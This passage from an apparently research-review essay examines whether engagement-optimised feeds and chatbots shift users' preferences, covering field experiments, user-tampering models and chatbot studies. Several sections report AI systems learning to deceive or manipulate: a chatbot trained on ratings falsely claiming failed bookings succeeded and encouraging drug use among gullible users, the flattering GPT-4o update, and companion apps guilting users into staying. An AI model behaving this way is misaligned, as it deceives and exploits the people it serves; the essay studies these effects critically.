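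The overall result is barely statistically significant. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one would still reach significance by chance about 40 per cent of the time. Agreement with the experiment on hostile posts makes chance a less likely explanation. However, the two effects are less similar than they look, because Piccardi and colleagues' two-degree effect covers only feelings about the other party, while Stray and colleagues' 1.5-degree effect combines feelings about both parties.

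People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. The ranking that moved insults and outrage down did not clearly worsen their experience.

### Beliefs, priorities and values

These experiments mostly measured opinions about current events, feelings about parties and how important people consider different issues. A change in any of these need not be a change in values. Suppose a voter moves crime from fifth to second on her list of priorities after two months on a new feed. She may now believe that crime has risen, or her beliefs may be the same but the feed keeps reminding her of the subject. She may also have come to care more about public order relative to other things, which would be a change in values. Researchers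 could help to distinguish these explanations by giving both groups the same accurate crime figures and then asking them to rank the issues again. If the difference between the groups disappeared, it probably came from different beliefs about crime.

Party identity and general ideology, the outcomes closest to values, have hardly moved. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues shift quickly, while deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change. The results are consistent with that explanation, but also with the view that feeds change opinions without changing values.

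Broad survey questions might also miss real changes. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* describes an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the ranking had no measurable effect on users' general well-being or on how meaningful they found their time on the platform. Facebook's researchers recommended asking about specific experiences instead. That is sensible for finding out whether a feed has become unpleasant, but less useful for testing whether feeds corrupt values, because a corrupted value should show up in general questions about what a person cares about.

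### What randomising individuals leaves out

All these experiments assigned feeds to individual users and compared those users with others on the same platform, so they cannot detect effects that reach both groups equally. Suppose, for illustration, that ranked feeds have made Americans ten degrees colder towards the other party. Two of those degrees come from the posts each person's own ranking selects, and eight come from politicians, journalists and friends who have learned to write posts that rank well. An experiment that changes one person's ranking could detect at most the first two degrees.

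D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, modelled one way users can affect each other. In their model, when someone on the reader's side of politics clicks on an article, the click adds 1 to the article's popularity. If that person also highlights the article, which represents liking or sharing it, the click adds 1 + η instead, where η is the platform's reward for active engagement.

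Suppose 100 moderates click on article A and one of them highlights it, while 20 hardliners on the same side click on article B and four highlight it. If η is 0, A wins by 100 to 20. If η is 100:

Article A: 99 + 101 = 200

Article B: 16 + (4 × 101) = 420

Article B now goes to the top for the moderates too, so more of them click on it. D'Ignazi and colleagues tested the idea with hundreds of people on a small news site they built. People chose more extreme and more polarised articles under a ranking that combined a large reward for highlighting with separate lists for left, centre and right than under a neutral ranking. The researchers measured clicks, not attitudes. If a real platform gave a few thousand people a neutral ranking, everyone else's clicks and shares would still determine which posts became popular.

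Creators have even less reason to respond to an experiment. A politician with two million followers won't soften her posts because a few thousand people have installed a browser extension, but she might if X changed the ranking for everyone. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did. That is likely if creators become more constructive, but some might instead learn to make hostile posts look constructive.

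Effects over many years are even harder to study. The longest of these experiments lasted six months, a small part of most adults' time on social media. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) used nearly a decade of data because news organisations adapt to a new ranking and users' changing behaviour alters what the algorithm shows. Such records can follow a whole platform for years, but without a comparison group it is hard to separate the ranking's effect from that of an election or a pandemic.

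Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, propose using platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build feeds and apps without the company's permission. Researchers could assign different rankings to whole communities, so that people and the creators they follow get the same ranking. They could also recruit people as they open their first account, before years of following accounts have shaped what they see.

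## Whether optimising for engagement rewards a system for changing its users

The field experiments showed that a ranking can shift some users' opinions, but not whether the shift increased clicks. Stuart Russell claims that such shifts do increase clicks, and that algorithms learn to cause them for that reason. In his book *Human Compatible*, he writes that the solution for an algorithm built to maximise clicks "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like to click on. He thinks people with extreme political views are easier to predict, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. According to Computing's *Social media*, he repeated the argument in his BBC Reith Lectures.

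Predictability matters because a feed has to predict what a user wants. Suppose a woman wants cooking videos on half her visits and political ones on the other half, and nothing in her record shows which she will want today. The feed's first video will be the wrong kind half the time. If she came to want politics on every visit, the same feed would always be right, and she would click more even though its method of predicting had not improved.

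A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, accepts that a sophisticated enough system would change its users to increase engagement, but doubts that present ones do. It reasons that changing people is hard, so any gain in engagement might be lost in noise or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing a preference from supplying information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may predictably watch its next ten videos, but perhaps only because she now knows the channel exists.

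### A model in which the user can change

Researchers often model a recommender as a decision process. At each step the system takes an action (such as showing a video), collects a reward (such as a click), and moves to a new state with some probability. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to search for the policy that collects the most reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

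The state is usually a record of what the user has clicked on. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the user's preferences, written θ, so that an action can change θ as well as earn a reward. In simplified symbols, a system that maximises clicks then maximises

R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + R(a₃; θ₃) + …

Here a₁ is the first item shown and R(a₁; θ₁) is the reward for showing it to a user with preferences θ₁. The reward for the second item depends on preferences that may already have changed.

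In an invented example, content that matches a user's current tastes gets 1 click a session. Content meant to change her tastes gets only 0.5 clicks a session at first, but each session of it has a 50% chance of changing them permanently, after which it gets 3 clicks a session.

| Session | Chance she has already changed | Expected clicks from pushing | Total from pushing | Total from matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
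| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2.38 | 4.63 | 3 |
| 4 | 7/8 | 2.69 | 7.31 | 4 |
| 5 | 15/16 | 2.84 | 10.16 | 5 |

Over one session, matching the user's existing preferences gets a reward of 1, while pushing her to change them gets 0.5. Over five sessions, pushing gets about 10.2 and matching gets 5. The best five-session policy is therefore to change the user's preferences, even though the reward counts only clicks.

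Suppose the woman would originally have valued the pushed content at 0.2 a session and the matched content at 1. By that standard, five sessions of pushing are worth 1 and five of matching are worth 5, so the policy that doubles her clicks gives her a fifth of the value.

A one-in-two chance of changing someone is implausibly high, but a long horizon can make up for a low chance. Over five sessions, pushing yields more reward if the chance is above about 11 per cent a session. Over 100 sessions, half a per cent is enough. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases in which a user has two possible sets of preferences and cannot change back. They prove that if the changed user yields a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged user ever could, influencing her is the best policy once the horizon is long enough.

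The result depends on how many clicks the changed user produces. Had that user produced only 1 click a session, pushing the user to change would never have increased total clicks, however long the horizon. The model shows when a system is rewarded for changing people, but not how often real people meet that condition.

### Short-sighted rankers and repeated tests

Many feeds rank posts by the predicted immediate responses to each one, which corresponds to a horizon of a single step. In the example, such a ranker would choose matching. This is the best reason to doubt Russell's account of the feeds he was describing.

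*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how the incentive can return anyway. It uses a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns half a point more immediately but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 points a step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Agents trained to count only the immediate reward learned to defect, as intended.

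The researchers then trained a population of these agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Many populations now ended up cooperating. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so selection kept them. The effect was stronger in larger populations.

A company that runs A/B tests also selects among versions of its ranker. Suppose it tests two versions built to maximise immediate clicks, and one has a quirk that leads it to change users' preferences. If the company compares clicks after one session, it will reject that version, which gets fewer clicks at first. If it compares them after two weeks and keeps each user in the same group throughout, later clicks from the users whose preferences changed will count in that version's favour. This can happen without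 anyone at the company intending or noticing it.

So a short horizon inside the ranker doesn't remove the incentive to change users from the company's process as a whole. But tests select only weakly for versions that change users, because they are limited to versions engineers have already produced and miss any effect that takes longer than the test to appear. Most winning versions probably win for more ordinary reasons, such as better predictions or faster loading. Russell's mechanism is therefore possible on ordinary platforms, but we can't conclude from this that it accounts for much of what they do.

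Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit from its actions goes to another learner. On a platform, this would mean moving users between versions of the feed every day or so. Swapping mostly worked in the simple games but failed in a simulated news service.

The researchers built two kinds of change into that news service: seeing an article made a user more interested in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw visited less. Recommenders that had gone through selection predicted clicks more accurately. They also shifted users' interests faster and further, but only among the more accurate recommenders; below 60 per cent accuracy, selection was associated with less change.

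The mix of users also changed, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type remained. A platform's users can therefore become more predictable because the unpredictable ones leave, even if nobody's preferences change. But Krueger and colleagues scored their recommenders on accuracy, and a company that counted total clicks would have a reason to keep the unpredictable users.

### Polarising simulated readers

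*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) turned Russell's claim into a definition. A system exploits "user tampering" if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations never affected anyone's later preferences.

In a discussion of the video *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, one commenter guessed that training would select the same recommendation system even if extreme videos didn't change viewers' politics, because those videos also get clicks in the short term. If the commenter is right, a feed full of extreme videos is not evidence that the system is changing viewers' politics.

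Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simulation because no one can train a commercial feed in a world where content has no effect on people. Their system recommended 30 posts to each reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" reader began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever partisan readers saw a post from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to 75 per cent. The researchers based this rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more partisan.

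The trained system first showed left-wing readers mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the readers' politics. In the second quarter of the session it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which got few clicks but hardened their views. It then showed them left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. The system had no way to polarise centrists in the simulation, and it showed them what they liked.

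A much cruder policy earned about as much by choosing sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then staying with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their system kept settling on tampering even though another policy would have done nearly as well. The similar result also suggests that deliberate tampering added little. The comparison is imperfect, though, because ten random posts would include about three from the opposing side, enough to polarise readers somewhat by accident.

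### A penalty for shifting preferences

If a reward for clicks can favour changing people, a designer could penalise the system for those changes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this on simulated users whose choices were less random when they had certain tastes, so a ranker could get more reward by moving users towards those tastes. A ranker that optimised over a long horizon moved nearly all users to the same narrow range of tastes. One that optimised over a short horizon moved them in the same direction, but less far.

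To decide which shifts to penalise, the researchers needed a baseline. They used two: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed, which stood in for having no recommender at all. They then scored what each user chose by the user's current preferences and by both baselines. These are the average totals:

| Ranker | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
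|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon ranker produced the most engagement, but its users would have got nothing from it by the standard of their original preferences. With the penalty, users kept choosing things they would originally have liked. The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes this loss as slight, but it is a 30 per cent fall, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

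A real platform can't observe users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from past choices and predict how a new ranker would change them. The network's estimates correctly placed the penalised ranker above the unpenalised one, but they understated the damage from the unpenalised one. Measured against users' initial preferences, its estimated score was 1.28, while its true score was −0.08.

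Both baselines can penalise changes that people would welcome. A man who slowly comes to love jazz has moved away from his initial preferences, and a random feed might never have played him any.

All these simulations also depend on invented psychology. Krueger and colleagues assumed that people grow fonder of whatever they see, while Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that partisans who see the other side's posts grow fonder of their own side's. A platform that designed a safeguard around one assumption might make things worse if the other were true. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), Curmei, Haupt and colleagues criticise recent models of changing preferences for having little basis in psychology and making implausible predictions.

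### Eight objectives, each with a flaw

Choosing a baseline means deciding whose judgement should count when a person's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight answers, assuming that the designer knows exactly how people's preferences would change.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment's value, as the person judges it then | Can reward making people easier to please |
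| Final reward | The value of everything, as the person judges it at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The value of everything, as the person judged it at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Value by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on those, and can still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time value, provided preferences develop as they would have anyway | Often leaves little to do except nothing |
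| Myopic reward | The value of the next step only | Permits influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | Value by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Unambiguous desirability | Value, provided that no self the person could become would prefer inaction | Often leaves nothing to do except nothing |

Final reward is the most permissive objective. In the earlier example, one pushed session changes half of users, who would then rate it at 3, while the rest would rate it at 0.5. The average is 1.75, compared with 1 for matching, so pushing scores higher even over a single session. Carroll and colleagues note that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

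A system judged by its users' initial preferences can still change those users, although this standard sounds safer. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial preferences would urge him to become a poet and then keep him at it while he was miserable.

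A myopic system can also go wrong by repeatedly choosing clickbait, which gets a click today but makes the user trust the feed less tomorrow. A system with a longer horizon would stop choosing it, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Lengthening the horizon therefore removes the incentive for some harmful kinds of influence but creates one for others, so a designer can't fix the problem by setting the horizon alone.

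The strictest objective has the opposite weakness. Suppose that showing Bob conspiracy theories would turn him into a believer who wanted more of them. Bob would object now to being shown any, but as a believer he would object to being shown none. Carroll and colleagues find that only inaction satisfies both selves. They conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. Philosophers disagree about which of a person's selves has the authority to make that judgement.

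### Chatbots trained for a thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots rather than feeds. They took a small Llama model that Meta had already trained for safety and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, users asked a chatbot for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed. Users gave the chatbot bad ratings when it admitted this, and it learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users told the chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. It learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

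Real people would not all reward such answers, so the researchers made most users in the second setting sensible and a few gullible. Even when only 2 per cent were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while giving the others ordinary advice. It still did so when that information didn't say outright that they were gullible. After the training, it scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

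The remedies were mostly disappointing. Mixing in safety examples reduced the harm only a little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, and it improved the chatbot's test scores, which could give its makers false confidence. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them, for instance by mentioning the weather at their destination.

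These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so manipulation did not require long conversations. Extending them to as many as ten turns did not make the chatbot noticeably more harmful, though Williams and colleagues suspect their training method was too unstable at that length for the comparison to be very informative.

The chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses its users already had rather than changing what they wanted. The exception was a setting where undecided users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to play down the risks because users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and rated its later answers more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up was unrealistic.

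Some evidence has since come from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings taught language models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. A larger case followed in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the model also endorsed harmful statements. OpenAI withdrew the update and said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

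According to Techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward, which may have weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in A/B tests, although some expert testers thought the chatbot seemed "slightly off". The episode supports the worry that A/B tests can favour influence nobody intended, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's users came to want more flattery.

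### Longer horizons on live platforms

The objection that feeds are short-sighted has also weakened because some platforms now train their ranking systems on what users do over many visits. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, did this in its main app. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, which still ranks videos by a weighted sum of predicted responses but chooses eight new weights each time a user requests more videos. Kuaishou used reinforcement learning to train it to shorten the gaps between a user's visits.

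Each later gap counts 5 per cent less than the one before, which gives the system an effective horizon of about 20 sessions. If the invented feed in the earlier example discounted its clicks at that rate, pushing would score higher than matching whenever a session had more than a 1.3 per cent chance of changing the user. Kuaishou's system therefore has a horizon at which the models predict an incentive to change people.

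The company randomly split its users between this system and an older method of setting the weights. After about 100 days, people with the new system opened the app 0.45 per cent more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2 per cent higher. Cai and colleagues say a gain of 0.1 per cent in daily users is statistically significant at this scale, which partly answers the forum post's point about noise.

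Other live tests have found even smaller gains. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024) reported a maximum improvement in next-day retention of 0.069 per cent, among less active users. In a two-week test, another retention system, *AURO* (2023), was the only method that increased the time people spent in the app.

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a ranker that Kwai, a live-streaming service in the Kuaishou group, gave to over 20 million users. It was trained on the long-run value of the relationship between each viewer and each streamer, and revenue rose by 38.64 per cent. The ranker is rewarded for building such relationships, and a viewer who grows attached to a streamer and starts buying gifts has plausibly acquired a new want. But the ranker may equally have shown viewers streamers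 they would have been glad to support anyway. When Kuaishou used the method for short videos, watch time rose by only 0.131 per cent.

None of these tests measured whether users' preferences had changed. The small average gains suggest that adding a long horizon to an already optimised feed doesn't transform most people's behaviour within a few months, but they don't rule out a large effect on a few. If one Kuaishou user in a hundred had begun to open the app 45 per cent more often and nobody else had changed, the average would have risen by the same 0.45 per cent. Given the experiment with gullible users, a platform would most need to check for a large effect on a few people.

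Audits of deployed feeds examine how well ranking matches what users want, and a feed can get this wrong without changing its users. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking selected political posts users didn't want, and Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that X's feed treats outrage as interest.

Researchers could test Russell's mechanism directly by giving some users a short-horizon ranker and others a long-horizon one for several months, then putting everyone on the same neutral feed and comparing what they choose and what they say they want. If the long-horizon group still preferred whatever had earned the platform most, that would be the first good evidence for the mechanism from real people. Some of the cooperation this would require already exists. Academics writing for the Social Science Research Council say they have spent two years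 working with Meta employees on an experimental Facebook ranking that responds to volunteers' own feedback over time.

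## Whether personalised, AI-generated content shifts preferences more

Kuaishou's ranker can only choose among videos that people have already made, which may not include the one that would hold a particular viewer longest. A generative model can produce new videos, measure how the viewer responds and then make more like the most successful ones. In principle, it could find stronger stimuli than any person has made and tailor them to one viewer. These stimuli wouldn't necessarily change what the viewer wants, because they might only appeal more strongly to preferences she already has.

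### Images that drive a neuron

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) ran this kind of search on single neurons in a part of the monkey brain that responds to objects and faces. They started with 40 images of random grey texture and measured how strongly a neuron fired in response to each. A program kept the ten images that produced the strongest firing and made 30 new ones by mixing and slightly altering the codes that had generated the old ones. They repeated this for up to 250 rounds, over one to three hours.

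When the researchers showed one neuron 2,550 natural images, it fired most in response to monkeys' faces and torsos. Three separate times, the search produced an odder image of a brown object topped by a small pink or brown patch with dark spots. Like Tinbergen's rod, the image had some features of the real thing but didn't depict it.

The best synthetic image drew a significantly stronger response than the best natural image in 24 of 46 experiments. In 21 others the difference was not significant, and in the remaining one a neuron fired slightly more at photographs of an animal caretaker in a mask and gown.

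Ponce's group needed no theory of what the neuron was for, but another method starts with a model of the neuron. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes how researchers first train an artificial network to predict a neuron's responses to natural images, then search for an image that the network predicts will excite the neuron most. Bashivan and colleagues used this approach on monkeys in 2019, and *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* extended it to people. A platform already has a network that predicts clicks. If it added a video generator, it could test thousands of videos on that network before showing the user any.

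Neural firing alone does not show that the monkeys wanted to see the images, and Ponce and colleagues did not test whether they liked them or would have sought them out. Each session lasted only as long as the monkey was willing to keep looking. The neurons' responses to ordinary pictures stayed about the same or fell slightly. The search exploited the neurons' existing sensitivities, with no sign that it created new ones.

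### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive. In its experiment, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of the opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would move towards its side were 81 per cent higher than with a human opponent who had none.

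Measuring what the personal data added requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it, rather than comparing GPT-4 with a person. The paper originally reported that difference as significant (p = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, attributed this to a calculation error. After the correction, the odds were 49 per cent higher with the data, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3 per cent lower to 128 per cent higher (p = 0.07). The data may have helped a good deal, but the experiment was too small to tell.

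A far larger study found a small benefit. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked 76,977 British adults how far they agreed with a political statement, before and after a conversation with a chatbot told to argue for one side. They varied the chatbot in several ways, with these effects on a 100-point scale of agreement:

| Change to the chatbot | Added persuasion (points) |
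|---|---|
| Giving it personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking the best of 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

The method in the fourth row is the closest to a feed because it ranks candidates, though here a chatbot generates them. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least a dozen replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. Ranking made a small open model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. It added only 0.63 points to the leading companies' models, perhaps because their replies vary less, which gives the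 ranker less to choose from.

Most of the methods that increased persuasion did so by adding factual claims, and the added claims were often wrong. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue from facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims don't seem to explain the increase in persuasion, though, because telling one model to make things up produced more false claims without making it more persuasive.

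Personalisation may matter more than the first row suggests. The personalised chatbots knew each person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, plus at most nine details such as age and party, whereas a feed may have years of clicks. Even a chatbot without personal data reads and answers the person's objections, so every conversation in the study was partly personalised. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) adds that a persuader can always ignore personal data, so the best personalised approach can't be worse than the best generic one. We don't yet know how much better it can be. An earlier experiment with GPT-4 by Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage from tailoring political messages, but their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) cautioned that this result might be a lower bound.

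A month after a single conversation of about nine minutes with GPT-4o, people retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial change in opinion. As with the feed experiments, however, people who agree with a policy after hearing 20 claims about it may have formed new beliefs without changing their values.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether using a chatbot changes how much people want one. They found a pattern in the internal activity of a Llama model that made it warmer and more likely to talk about itself and claim feelings. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk with for five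 to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. The rates of change in the paper imply that ratings of the warm versions fell about 3 points over the month while ratings of the cold ones rose nearly 4, so more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold versions more engaging.

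Measures of wanting showed a different pattern. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose in every group, slightly faster with the warm ones. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm version also scored 5.8 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. In a separate group who had only one conversation, warmth made no detectable difference a month later.

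This result resembles Berridge's split between wanting and liking. It bears on preference shifts more directly than the feed experiments do, because the researchers randomised the stimulus and then asked about a want. But the want was a stated intention, recorded as the trial was ending, so the answers don't show whether it lasted. The rise in sadness came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may have been ordinary regret at an ending.

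Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 23 per cent came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they call a sign of dependency forming. The chatbot's warmth can account for only a little of this. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, which implies rates of roughly 25 per cent with warm versions and 21 per cent with cold ones. Random variation in the ratings would also produce some cases whatever the chatbot was like.

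Warmth had something like a bliss point. Attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a moderate dose, half the strongest one, and the warmest version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was at a little over half the peak dose. Personalisation, here a memory of the person's earlier conversations, had almost no effect on liking or on the wish for more. People noticed when a chatbot had this memory, but they also rated warm chatbots as more personalised even without it.

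A month of conversations with the warm versions did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health compared with a month with the cold ones. If the warm versions made people want something, the researchers detected no lasting benefit to them.

### Chatbots that resist goodbyes

Commercial companion apps can go beyond a friendly manner and pressure users to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six of them. A language model played the user and said goodbye after a brief chat, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies tried to delay the exit through guilt, curiosity or even pretended force. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz and 13.5 per cent on Chai. Flourish, a well-being app built by a public benefit corporation, never tried to delay the exit.

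The audit doesn't establish that the companies designed these replies. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, so a clingy reply there may just fit the role a user wrote. But the companies earn money from longer use, so they have little reason to remove replies that prolong it.

The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 American adults said goodbye and received one of six responses. Those who got a polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed another 16 seconds. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60 more messages and stayed another 98 seconds. They stayed out of curiosity, while other replies, such as one in which the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm, worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment explained none of the extra use, and in a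 sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

These people's preferences were intact, since they wanted to leave and said so. The result fits the self-control view better than the corruption view, although politeness helped keep them there, as temptation does in Kleinberg's model. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to abandon the app. Kleinberg's model predicts this too, because its users quit once visits are no longer worth it.

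### Training for approval

A chatbot can learn to please people without anyone designing it to. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, then published a second, fuller account of what had happened, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the chatbot's memory of each user, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they produced a model that endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

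OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before release, and it gave more weight to the good A/B results than to its expert testers' unease. It also found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. That finding is one of the few hints from a live product that personalisation and approval-seeking can reinforce each other.

Kirk's trial suggests why such ratings mislead. A company that asked for approval after one conversation would have seen the warm versions when they were most attractive, and could not have known that people would grow to like the others.

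Competition for an audience may push models in a similar direction. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small open models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each task a model wrote two versions, 20 simulated people played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In the more elaborate of their two methods, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. These are the results of that method. The gain is how far above 50 per cent the trained model scored against its untrained self, and the last two columns give the percentage of messages that another model flagged as untruthful:

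| Task and model | Gain (points) | Untruthful before | Untruthful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The fifth row contains El and Zou's most striking figure, a 189 per cent rise in disinformation. This is an increase from about 17 false posts to 49 out of 1,024. In one of the 49, the trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the news article had given at least 78. Llama became more truthful on the same task while also winning more often, and Qwen became less truthful about products while gaining almost no sales, so lying and success did not always rise together. The decline in truthfulness in five of the six rows is still worrying, because the researchers had instructed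 the models to stay truthful.

The audience was also simulated. Real people shown pairs of Llama's product pitches chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent. The gain in sales carried over to humans, but El and Zou did not test this for elections or social media. The simulated audience had fixed tastes, like the simulated users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, so a model could persuade it but could not change its preferences.

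### Generated feeds and music

If generated content were already much more compelling than what people make, we might expect it to be taking over the market. OpenAI launched a feed of entirely generated video in its Sora app, announced in *Sora 2 is here* (2025), and Meta opened a similar feed called Vibes at about the same time. Sora has been unavailable since April 2026. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive became hooked on TikTok while researching it for Sora, and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday. The headline implies that OpenAI closed Sora for that reason, but the article attributes the closure to the cost of computing power. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes the app as one of several "side projects" that used too much server capacity, and reports that the company now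 hopes to bring the model back. The closure is therefore better evidence of how expensive video is to generate than of weak demand for it.

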